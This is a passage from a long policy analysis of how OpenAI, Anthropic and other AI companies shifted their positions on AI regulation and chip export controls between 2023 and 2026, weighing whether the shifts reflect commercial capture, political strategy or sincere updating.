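OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 Lehane wrote to Newsom without naming the bill. He proposed that California treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already said it would sign the code, which requires outside evaluation, so the proposal was stricter than the March submission in one respect. But a company could instead choose the federal agreement, whose terms it would help negotiate. When Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards harmonising state and federal rules.

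In June 2026 Altman spent a week lobbying in Washington. President Trump had just signed an executive order that asked, but did not require, developers to let the government test new models for up to 30 days before full release. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, citing unnamed people familiar with his message, reported that Altman wanted Congress to reject any requirement for federal approval. It said he asked instead for more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more scientists who understood cyberattacks, biological weapons and national security.

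The Next Web called this consistent with OpenAI's earlier positions, but it matches only those from 2024 and 2025. In 2023, Altman wanted an agency that could refuse or withdraw a licence. Better tests would help the government find dangers, but under Altman's June proposal it could not use the results to stop a release.

His public position soon moved again. On a visit to Washington in late July, he told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) reported that he also discussed a security breach with lawmakers during the visit.

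By 10 September OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules based on what models could do. Its request included testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI also supported the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described the company as the most supportive of bipartisan talks on AI in the Senate Commerce Committee.

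These requests restored much of what Altman had proposed in 2023, but it is unclear whether they included a licence. An evaluation gate could mean only that a company must complete certain tests before release, which would be compatible with his opposition in June to government approval. If the government could also block a model's release, the gate would in effect be a licence.

Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) reported that Altman had promised to slow down without waiting for Congress and had insisted that pacing AI did not mean stopping it. The promise mattered because, as PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported the same day, neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

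### xAI and Google DeepMind

Elon Musk was at least as worried as Altman in 2023. In March that year he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and in September he said AI needed a "referee". He later supported SB 1047. In July 2025 his company xAI signed only the safety chapter of the European code, calling other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation". That decision and xAI's lawsuit against Colorado were both consistent with accepting some rules against catastrophe while resisting other kinds of rules.

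Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, joined Altman and Amodei in May 2023 in signing a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year he suggested an international body modelled on the United Nations climate panel. But Google told the Commerce Department in June 2023 that existing agencies should handle AI in their own fields, without a new central regulator.

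TechTarget reported that in March 2025 Google asked the White House to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". This was less of a reversal than OpenAI's, because Google had never asked for licences. The contrast was mainly between Hassabis's warnings and the lobbying by Google, his company's parent.

OpenAI's request for federal preemption of state laws was also common. Just Security listed preemption among the main themes of the submissions it compared. But Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that the companies did not agree on everything.

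### Why OpenAI changed

One explanation is the change of government. Lima-Strong noted that Trump had made removing "barriers" to AI a priority, and Lehane's submission opened with a quotation from one of Trump's executive orders. The change could explain why OpenAI went from asking for federal regulation to asking for a voluntary scheme, but not its earlier opposition to SB 1047, which began while Biden was president.

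Others pointed to the company's growth. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, reported that half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the summer of 2024. Nearly 20 percent of employees now worked in sales. Goldman also noted that Altman barely mentioned safety in 2025, after mentioning it dozens of times in 2023. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users by then, so any delay to a new model would have cost the company much more than in 2023.

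Investors may have mattered too. At the 2023 hearing Marcus warned that "missions drift" and said that OpenAI was largely beholden to Microsoft. Altman stressed in his written testimony that a non-profit controlled the company, that it capped investors' profits and that Microsoft had no seat on the board. In 2025 he defended a restructuring that he said would help OpenAI raise capital, and promoted Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project. OpenAI therefore had a stronger commercial motive to avoid delays, though this does not show that the motive decided its policy.

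OpenAI attributed the change to competition with China and Altman's growing fear of excessive regulation. Altman did not say what he had learned that made him more afraid. His clearest example was Europe's slow approvals, but he already had doubts about the EU's AI Act in 2023. Graham had also already raised competition with China that year. Altman replied that there had to be standards or controls with "global effect", and he did not suggest weakening American rules. DeepSeek later made the competition look closer, which could justify some change in position, but Altman played down DeepSeek's importance.

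### Where OpenAI and Anthropic parted

In 2023, the chief executives of both companies asked for compulsory testing before release, but both later asked for weaker requirements. In 2025, the companies signed the European code while resisting similar requirements in the United States. By September 2026, both wanted Congress to require outside evaluation.

Anthropic and OpenAI differed most in how far they retreated. In 2025 Anthropic still wanted a federal transparency law, the second of the five levels of obligation, while OpenAI's March submission went no further than voluntary promises, the first level. Anthropic came to view SB 1047 favourably and endorsed SB 53. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and sought a way for companies to satisfy SB 53 through other agreements. In election spending, OpenAI's president backed Leading the Future, while Anthropic funded its opponents.

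Amodei and Altman disagreed most clearly in June 2026, when Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or deter dangerous releases, while Altman was reportedly asking Congress not to require government approval.

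## Did Anthropic change its view of export controls and racing China?

Anthropic has wanted to keep advanced chips away from America's adversaries since at least 2023 and has asked for increasingly tight controls. Its view of racing China changed more. In 2023 Amodei valued an American lead because it would leave room for strict regulation at home. From October 2024 he also wanted democracies to build AI quickly and gain military superiority from it. In September 2026 he asked the whole industry to slow down, while still opposing chip sales to China.

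Denying a rival chips lets a country slow down, which it can't do if it relies on outbuilding the rival. People often treat the two approaches as one policy because both widen a lead, but Amodei distinguished them in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. He said that the more the US accelerated to stay ahead, the less time it would have to be careful.

### Denying China chips

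When Amodei asked the Senate in July 2023 to secure the AI supply chain, he wrote of "bad actors" and adversaries but did not name China. By January 2025 China was his main subject. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025), he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote that Chinese companies were evading export controls by using shell companies to set up data centres in other countries. They wanted those countries to get American chips only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts.

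In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to restrict the H20, an Nvidia chip that companies could still sell to China under existing rules. According to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025), Anthropic also wanted countries to sign anti-smuggling agreements before hosting certain data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.

In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic commented on the Biden administration's diffusion rule. OpenAI had asked the government to loosen the rule, but Anthropic mostly wanted to tighten it. Countries in the middle tier could buy the equivalent of 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted a lower limit because smugglers could keep buying just under the current one. It also asked for more money for enforcement and warned that any delay would give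 Chinese firms time to stockpile chips. However, it thought middle-tier countries with secure data centres should get more chips through agreements between governments.

Those comments also started a quarrel with Nvidia. Anthropic had mentioned smugglers who hid processors in fake pregnancy bellies and packed chips alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that American firms should innovate and not "tell tall tales", Fortune reported. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled* traced both stories to real cases, involving a woman caught in 2022 and two men caught in 2023. But they are poor evidence of large-scale AI chip smuggling, since the woman was carrying 200 CPUs, which are general-purpose processors. Anthropic later cited a much better example, a federal case against three people accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

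Anthropic also restricted its own sales. Its terms already barred customers in China, and on 4 September 2025 it extended the ban to companies more than 50 percent owned by firms in China or other unsupported regions, wherever those companies operated. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explained that Chinese law can force firms to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. It added that such customers might use distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and then compete with American companies.

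The ban went further than Amodei himself had recommended. In February he told ChinaTalk that American companies should rent their models to China for work such as drug development and energy production, and block only the dangerous uses. Anthropic's terms included no exception for such work, either then or after September.

The next dispute was over the H200, which Anthropic considered close in performance to Nvidia's best chips. In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, urged senators to resist pressure to allow its sale to China (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). He had worked on Biden's National Security Council but said that administration had not acted decisively or fast enough. Trump moved to allow the sales anyway. Amodei compared them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling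 Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reports that he lobbied senators in February and that Elizabeth Warren announced a bipartisan bill to ban certain chip sales after a private meeting with him.

Anthropic's clearest change on chips was about Chinese companies renting them in foreign data centres. In February 2025 Amodei called this "less immediate" because the US could cut off access at any moment, though he thought it would eventually have to stop, at least at scale. (Semafor reported that this remark was about the diffusion rule itself, but the transcript shows that he meant rented chips.) By May 2026 Anthropic listed foreign data centres among the main loopholes. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington in September to crack down on them. This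 extended his earlier position but did not reverse it.

### From caution to a lead for democracies

In 2023 Anthropic was wary of racing, and Amodei accepted that safety rules might slow AI development. But he did not want the US to stop alone, and wrote that giving up AI would hand its power and risks to adversaries "who do not share our values".

Amodei's emphasis changed in October 2024, when he proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it, until its adversaries were better off accepting the same offer than competing. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed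 and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

Amodei's 2024 proposal for "scaling quickly" is hard to reconcile with his caution in 2023. He also changed his reason for wanting a lead over adversaries. In 2023, the lead was meant to answer the objection that strict regulation would help them. By 2024, its purpose was to stop authoritarian governments from overpowering democracies, and he didn't suggest using any of it to slow down.

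The January 2025 article with Pottinger went further. The two men wrote that AI could extend American military pre-eminence, and welcomed Trump's promises to speed up data-centre construction and cut "burdensome regulations". In December, Chhabra told senators that the US and its allies should keep as large a lead as possible.

thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found Amodei's next long essay, from January 2026, "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". That is fair if the comparison starts in October 2024, but less so if it starts with the Senate testimony.

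In May 2026 Anthropic published *2028*, a paper on competition with China. *2028* objects to the word "race" because the competition has no finish line, but then calls the contest for AI leadership "in large part a race for compute". It proposes to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing chip controls, stopping distillation and promoting exports of American AI.

The following month, Amodei wrote about the coalition again in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He proposed that members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries, and he called two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. Under his proposal, members would also defend one another and jointly produce AI-powered drones and cyberdefences.

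Two parts of the plan were more developed than in 2024. Members would coordinate their safety rules on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would have to reject using AI for repression. Any country that met these standards could join, and ideally every country eventually would. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* called this "Cold War logic in AI clothing", which describes the blocs and the weapons reasonably well but leaves out the safety rules.

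### The argument of the DeepSeek essay

Amodei made his fullest case for chip controls in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1 and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued from five premises that the controls now mattered even more. He was responding to the view that if a Chinese company could build a strong model cheaply, the controls had either failed or mattered less than people had thought.

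Amodei first argued that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A delay of ten years would defeat his argument, because China would have time to build its own advanced chips. He told ChinaTalk that China probably would catch up in 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. His forecast has since slipped a little, though not enough to weaken the argument much. In June 2026 he thought such systems were likely if progress continued for another year or two.

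Next, Amodei claimed that building such AI would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek had reported spending only $6 million on training V3, the model underneath R1, which seemed to contradict him. He answered that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year. He estimated that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, so its low cost was roughly on trend. Cheaper training also doesn't reduce the demand for chips, he argued, because companies spend the savings on training better models. He added that DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion.

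This reply deals well with the $6 million figure, but the small American lead is harder to explain. By May 2026, after more than three years of controls, Anthropic still put that lead at only "at least several months". The company blamed smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation. Anthropic risks making its theory impossible to refute, because it can say the controls work when China falls behind and need tightening when China keeps up. The theory would be seriously weakened if a Chinese company matched the best American models without much access to American chips or models. Anthropic cited reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance had all trained leading models on restricted American chips, which suggests this had not yet happened.

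The third premise was that only well-enforced export controls could stop China from getting millions of chips. Amodei accepted that smugglers could move tens of thousands, but thought it would be very hard to hide purchases worth $10 billion or more. Critics reply that the controls push China to make its own chips. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026) argued that the US had given its rivals a reason to build their own infrastructure when it should have been "getting them hooked on ours". Chhabra answered that China's leaders want independence from foreign technology whatever the US does. Anthropic's May 2026 paper noted that China's big chip programmes began years before the controls, and cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

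Theft is a more serious objection, because China wouldn't need to train a model that it could steal. The ChinaTalk interviewer pointed out that the US government had failed to protect even its commerce secretary's emails. Amodei thought that keeping the best models secure for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves. He also said that a thief would find it much harder to develop the next model than to run the stolen one. Anthropic's China strategy depended on protection it did not yet have. Its own security was then at the second level of its scale, and only the fourth and fifth levels were meant to stop governments.

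Amodei's fourth premise was that one leading bloc would be better than two. If both sides had millions of chips, he wrote, China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead. If China didn't have them, only the US and its allies would have the most powerful AI, at least for a time. Amodei didn't address in the essay that a government that expects to fall behind for good has a motive to attack or sabotage its rival first. The closest he came was the 2024 proposal to share AI's benefits with countries that stopped competing.

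Others doubt that the leading bloc would deserve its power. Current Affairs called Amodei's view of good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and objected that he was handing more power to the American military under Trump. He partly answered this in June 2026 by proposing a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the US and limits on mass surveillance. But neither was law, and he argued for an American lead without waiting for either to pass.

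Last, he suggested that a temporary lead might become lasting, because AI systems can help to build better ones, though he called this only a possibility. This idea conflicts with his later defence of the lead as time for safety work, because American companies would have to keep improving their models at full speed to extend the lead this way, but slow down to use it for safety. In the ChinaTalk interview shortly afterwards, he was more modest, saying that a lead of more than two years wasn't feasible and that the US should use its position to negotiate international rules.

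### Does the argument feed the race?

Tegmark, who had also attacked Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, called the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's own security interests. The worry is that leaders on both sides will rush if they believe the winner will dominate the world, and that winning won't help a country if nobody can yet control the AI it builds.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that he still feared a race, and that an even one would be the worst kind because neither side could risk pausing. If the US had a two-year lead, he said, "maybe we can spend six months" of it making US systems safe. He admitted that the plan might be futile. The May 2026 paper added that close competition would push companies to release models without proper safety checks and would make governments reluctant to regulate.

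This is a good defence of chip controls, since they can widen the gap without making American companies go faster, but not of "scaling quickly", which uses up the time the controls are supposed to provide. A lead over China also doesn't by itself stop American companies from racing one another. Amodei's solution was a law that could bind them all. But in 2025, when he was pressing hardest for a lead, the only safety duty he asked Congress to impose was disclosure.

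He also helped opponents of regulation by telling ChinaTalk that their argument that China would jump ahead if the US slowed itself down was "absolutely correct". Eight months later, defending SB 53, he said the real danger was chip sales, not one state's law. The two statements are compatible, because a disclosure law like SB 53 barely slows anyone down. But the first is a strong argument against the testing rules he had wanted in 2023, unless the US already has a comfortable lead.

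Chip controls may also make cooperation harder. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he also urged Washington not to sell China chips or chipmaking equipment, and Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script. Anthropic thinks safety talks go best when the US is well ahead. A lead may give the US more bargaining power, but a country whose rival is deliberately holding it back has little reason to agree to keep the gap where it is. But Amodei's understanding was that China had shown little interest in earlier American approaches on AI safety, so it is unclear how much cooperation the controls have prevented.

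### Does it mainly hurt Anthropic's competitors?

The Decoder reported in January 2026 that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. The charge has some basis when it comes to China. Chip controls hold back DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, and Amodei had said that DeepSeek might now be one of the few companies able to train leading models. Rules against distillation would protect Claude directly. Anthropic also cited competition with American companies as one reason for the September 2025 ban.

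Amodei answered the charge that month in Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025), saying that Anthropic was applying the same principle to its own product as to chips and that this was "not some attempt to manipulate" the chip market. The ban had cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That was probably at least 3 percent of sales, based on the $7 billion a year he reported in October.

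The sacrifice is evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because a company might give up some customers to keep them from becoming rivals. But the controls did nothing to hold back OpenAI or Google, which were much closer competitors. Anthropic also didn't try to spare its investors Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips. Chhabra asked the Senate to block exports of H200-class chips "manufactured by any company".

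The safety defence applies to export controls too. If the controls allow more time to make AI safe, it doesn't matter much that they also help Anthropic. But this defence depends on Anthropic using that time for safety, and it could use it to sell more products instead.

### How would Anthropic use the time?

Amodei at first spoke only generally of strict standards at home. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy promised a pause but did not tie it to the size of the lead over China. In February 2025, Amodei gave a specific figure for slowing down, six months out of a two-year lead, but did not explain who would decide to slow down, what would trigger the decision or what researchers would do in the meantime. He mentioned no such plan in the DeepSeek essay or the article with Pottinger.

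The May 2026 paper is the most telling because it describes the future Anthropic wanted. In its good scenario for 2028, the US is 12 to 24 months ahead and "the lead is growing". American companies keep releasing much more capable models, and businesses adopt them quickly. Democracies have time to set rules, but nobody slows down. If the US were using part of its lead to improve safety, the lead would be shrinking, or at least growing more slowly.

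In November 2026, Amodei filled much of this gap by proposing a waiting period on self-improvement and a government power to block training. Both are specific ways to use a lead, but he proposed them more than three years after he first gave the lead as a reason to regulate.

In December Amodei ruled out a pause by the US alone. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported that he thought the chances of China joining a pause were "very low", "but we should try". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, added that the pause would have to be verifiable. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), Amodei doubted that an agreement to pause would last and preferred to slow AI down worldwide through national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation.

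His refusal is consistent with his earlier reasoning only if the American lead was still too small to allow a pause. Anthropic estimated in May that the lead was at least several months, which suggests that it was too small. A six-month pause might have used up all of that lead, but it would have left 18 months of the two-year lead he had hoped for.

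## What evidence could separate capture, strategy and sincere updating?

Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for strict rules in 2023, later asked for much less, and asked for strict rules again in 2026. Three explanations could each produce that pattern:

- **Commercial capture.** The company's need for revenue, investors and market position came to set its policy positions. With less money at stake, its leaders would have kept asking for more.
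- **Strategic adaptation.** Leaders kept their aims and changed what they asked for to fit what was politically possible. If a stronger law could have passed, they would have asked for it.
- **Sincere updating.** Evidence or argument changed what the leaders believed. They would have changed position even if the money and the politics had stayed the same.

The explanations can also combine. O'Mahoney (2015), in *Why did they do that?*, distinguishes overlapping reasons, which all favour the same act, from nested ones, where one goal is a means to another. In 2025 Amodei might have asked only for disclosure because stricter rules would have cost Anthropic money, could not have passed and seemed premature to him. If each reason was enough by itself, no single one explains his choice. Nested reasons are especially hard to separate at Anthropic, which argued from the start that safety research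 needs the largest models. Building those models requires revenue, so a leader protecting revenue for that purpose could truthfully call the same decision commercial or strategic.

A sincere belief that suits the business is the hardest to detect. A chief executive who would lose money from a testing law may read the arguments against it more charitably, hear them often from investors, and end up believing them. Under the definitions above, this is commercial capture even though nobody lied, because the belief would not have formed without the financial incentive.

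Jacobs's *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas* sets a similar standard for using ideas to explain political decisions. A researcher has to show that the decision makers held a belief, that it shaped their choice, and that it did not simply follow from their material circumstances. Evidence that Altman or Amodei meant what he said meets only the first requirement, so it doesn't rule out capture.

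### Commercial capture and regulatory capture

Commercial capture means that financial pressures come to control a company's policy, whereas regulatory capture means that the company comes to control the state's. The economist George Stigler (1971) gave the classic account of regulatory capture, describing how fairly small groups, such as industries and occupations, get the state to use its powers in their favour. He argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. An anniversary essay in ProMarket says that he overclaimed.

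*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition of regulatory capture, which covers weak rules as well as strict ones. Regulatory capture requires both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that caused it. Commercial capture requires neither, because a company could weaken its position for money and then lose the vote, leaving the state uncaptured.

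The two charges can lead to opposite predictions. In Stigler's version, a large company welcomes strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford. R Street, a free-market think tank, makes this accusation about AI. It calls safety concerns the "Baptist" justification for big companies' pursuit of favours, after an old story in which Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers support it for profit. Under commercial capture, as critics of Anthropic usually allege it, the company would resist strict rules because they delay products.

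Amodei's 2023 request for compulsory tests supports the charge that he wanted to hurt rivals and counts against the charge that he wanted weak rules out of greed. If critics treat every strict proposal as an attack on rivals and every weak one as greed, no evidence could refute their theory.

There is some reason to doubt the Stigler version. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades. Only three of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted touched on using AI policy to affect competition. In one, an economist said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that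 their competitors have to bear the same costs. This motive fits transparency rules well, since the leading developers already published safety plans. Endorsing such a rule is therefore weak evidence that a company is sacrificing its own interests.

### How a convenient belief can form

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, gives a more detailed account of how people come to share an industry's views. He argued that "cultural capture" partly explains why American regulators favoured the banks before the 2008 crisis, often without obvious personal gain. Cultural capture works through "shared but not explicitly stated understandings about the world". He described three ways it happens: regulators trust people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of high status, and adopt the views of people they know socially.

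Kwak supported this with experiments. In one, people gave more money to members of their own group than to outsiders. In another, they offered more to participants the experimenters had labelled "stars", although the labels were effectively random. He also told of a visitor from a bank regulator who said "No, I'm one of you" when an executive at a large financial institution mistook the visitor for a member of the new consumer protection bureau's team.

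Kwak was writing about officials, but his theory could plausibly extend to company leaders, because a founder who started out among safety researchers may now spend most working days with investors, customers and cloud suppliers. But many of Anthropic's staff and friends care a great deal about AI risk, and the same social pressures could pull its leaders towards stricter rules. The theory doesn't predict which group will have more influence.

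Cultural capture is also very hard to test. Kwak accepted that researchers usually can't prove it decided an outcome, because people always have several possible reasons for their beliefs. In a blog post on the original paper, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he wrote that the hard part had been distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". He fully conceded the problem in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016).

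One partial test is whether people with no financial stake changed their minds at the same time and for the same reasons as Anthropic's leaders. If they did, sincere updating is more likely. The experts Newsom appointed recommended transparency rules in 2025, which is some evidence of this kind. But academics aren't a perfectly independent comparison, because in ten of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, participants identified influence over academia as a way for AI companies to shape policy.

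### What researchers know about AI lobbying

Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics, funders and think-tank experts in January and February 2024. None of the people they contacted worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Interviewees most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 interviews) and direct advocacy (13). The researchers give Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of agenda-setting, but say agenda-setting isn't always harmful. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, but did not think companies had captured American AI policy yet. The interviews took place before nearly all of the fight over SB 1047, so we can't use them to settle questions about it.

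The researchers also wrote that many companies that support AI regulation in public are "often much less supportive in private". If this were true of Anthropic, it would be important evidence for commercial capture. But they based the statement on earlier reports about the industry, not on their interviews.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger count. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, hiring former officials and "ethics washing", and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The paper calls regulatory capture an emergency but says the study doesn't measure how much capture occurs. The study records what companies and governments did and how they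 justified it, which is little evidence of whether a company's leaders believed their own arguments.

Lobbying disclosure forms have a similar gap, because they give the subject and the money spent but not what the lobbyist asked for. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, had reported working on AI issues. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1 million. Anthropic's money could have paid for lobbying for stronger rules, weaker ones or chip controls.

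Transcripts of the private meetings would help, but less than people might expect. O'Mahoney argues that private settings do not systematically reveal true reasons. A chief executive talking privately to worried staff or investors still has an audience to please. If the private and public accounts differ, at least one is probably tailored to its listeners, and it could be the private one.

### Lessons from Medicare

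Political scientists have had the same argument about older laws. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, use the term "problem of preferences" for the difficulty that a group's stated position may reflect the best it thinks it can get rather than what it wants. By this reasoning, Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 shows that it preferred the bill to no bill, or at least wanted people to think so, but not whether it would have preferred something stronger.

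*The "Problem of Preferences"* (Broockman, 2012) examines business support for Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans passed in 1965. A representative of the National Association of Manufacturers had said that industry could "strongly" support what became one part of the programme. But Broockman found from archives, including the association's papers and President Johnson's recorded phone calls, that key business groups had opposed Medicare throughout. They backed limited alternatives to head off a larger programme once the 1964 election made some version almost certain to pass.

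Broockman lists several reasons to misstate a preference, and two bear closely on Anthropic. A group may exaggerate its support for a compromise it expects to be the best available, or hold back support for a bill it likes in order to win concessions. Anthropic's "support if amended" letter on SB 1047 could have been a bargaining move of the second kind, or it could have expressed real objections.

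Evidence that a position was tactical also doesn't distinguish strategic adaptation from commercial capture. A company that has kept its safety aims and wants strong rules might settle for SB 53 as a tactic, but so might a company that no longer has those aims and wants to prevent strong rules.

Broockman's solution is to compare what a group says at different times and to different audiences. For Anthropic, that means comparing its positions in Sacramento, Washington and Brussels, before and after each election. This is probably the best method available, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, studied the same fight over Medicare and concluded that scholars had wrongly dismissed real business support as camouflage. He also found deep divisions within business that official statements had hidden. Broockman and Swenson disagreed even with half a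 century of hindsight, and there is much less evidence on AI companies.

### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | Commercial capture | Strategic adaptation | Sincere updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Positions shift around funding rounds, big contracts or products that a rule would delay | Positions shift after elections, vetoes and changes in what can pass | Positions shift after new findings about AI or about how rules work |
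| Private lobbying and public words | Lobbyists ask for weaker rules than the company supports in public | Requests vary with the audience but serve the same safety aim, and may be stronger in private | Private and public requests match |
| Costs | The company accepts only small costs, or ones that bring a commercial return | The company accepts costs that make a good law more likely | The company accepts whatever costs the new belief implies |
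| Reasons stated in advance | Leaders give new reasons after the position changes | Leaders state the aim early but may keep the tactics quiet | Leaders say beforehand what would change their minds, and it then happens |
| Reversal | The position returns when the commercial interest changes | Stronger requests return when politics allows | The position stays until new evidence arrives, whatever happens to money or politics |

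Timing often separates the three explanations poorly, although it looks the easiest to check. Trump's election, fast revenue growth and the release of DeepSeek's R1 came within months of one another, so a change of position in early 2025 fits all three. Jacobs warns that beliefs and interests often align because people with power tend to choose representatives who already agree with them. For example, investors who dislike regulation may prefer founders who dislike it too. He recommends looking at a long period, which gives money, politics and beliefs more chance to change separately.

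Reasons stated before an event are better evidence than explanations written afterwards, because nobody can tailor reasons to an event that hasn't happened yet. Jacobs points out that politicians have an incentive to exaggerate their public-spirited motives, even years later in memoirs, and the same applies to a chief executive's essays. But O'Mahoney considers it excessive to dismiss all such statements, and dated ones can at least show whether someone's stated reasons stayed the same.

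The cost of a policy position helps distinguish capture, strategy and sincere updating only if the company had a cheaper option and got no commercial return, so Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers is ambiguous evidence.

### A worked example

Simple arithmetic can illustrate how much evidence one act provides. Suppose someone initially gives capture, strategy and sincere updating a probability of one third each, then considers Anthropic's opposition to the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. The numbers are illustrative guesses. Jacobs has also worked on formal versions of this kind of reasoning, according to the University of British Columbia.

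A company that mainly wanted fewer rules would probably have welcomed the moratorium or kept quiet, so opposition gets a probability of 0.2 under capture. It gets 0.5 under strategy, because a leader who wanted a federal law might value the pressure from state laws but hesitate to fight the party in power. It gets 0.6 under updating, because a leader who had come to believe in disclosure rules would want someone to be able to pass them. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to one.

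| | Capture | Strategy | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability of opposing the moratorium | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.067 | 0.167 | 0.200 |
| Result, after dividing by the total of 0.433 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The act lowers the probability of capture by more than half, but it barely helps distinguish strategy from sincere updating, which remain close in probability.

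Even the result on capture depends on the guessed probabilities. Anthropic's reputation for safety may help it win customers and recruit staff, so a purely commercial company in its position might also have opposed the moratorium. If the probability of opposing it under capture is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the probability of capture falls only to 0.27, with strategy at 0.33 and sincere updating at 0.40.

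The evidence from the moratorium favours updating over strategy by only 6 to 5. Starting from even odds, we would need about twelve independent pieces of evidence of that strength to reach 9 to 1. A single memo from 2025 could shift the odds more if it said that Anthropic still wanted compulsory tests but should wait for a friendlier Congress.

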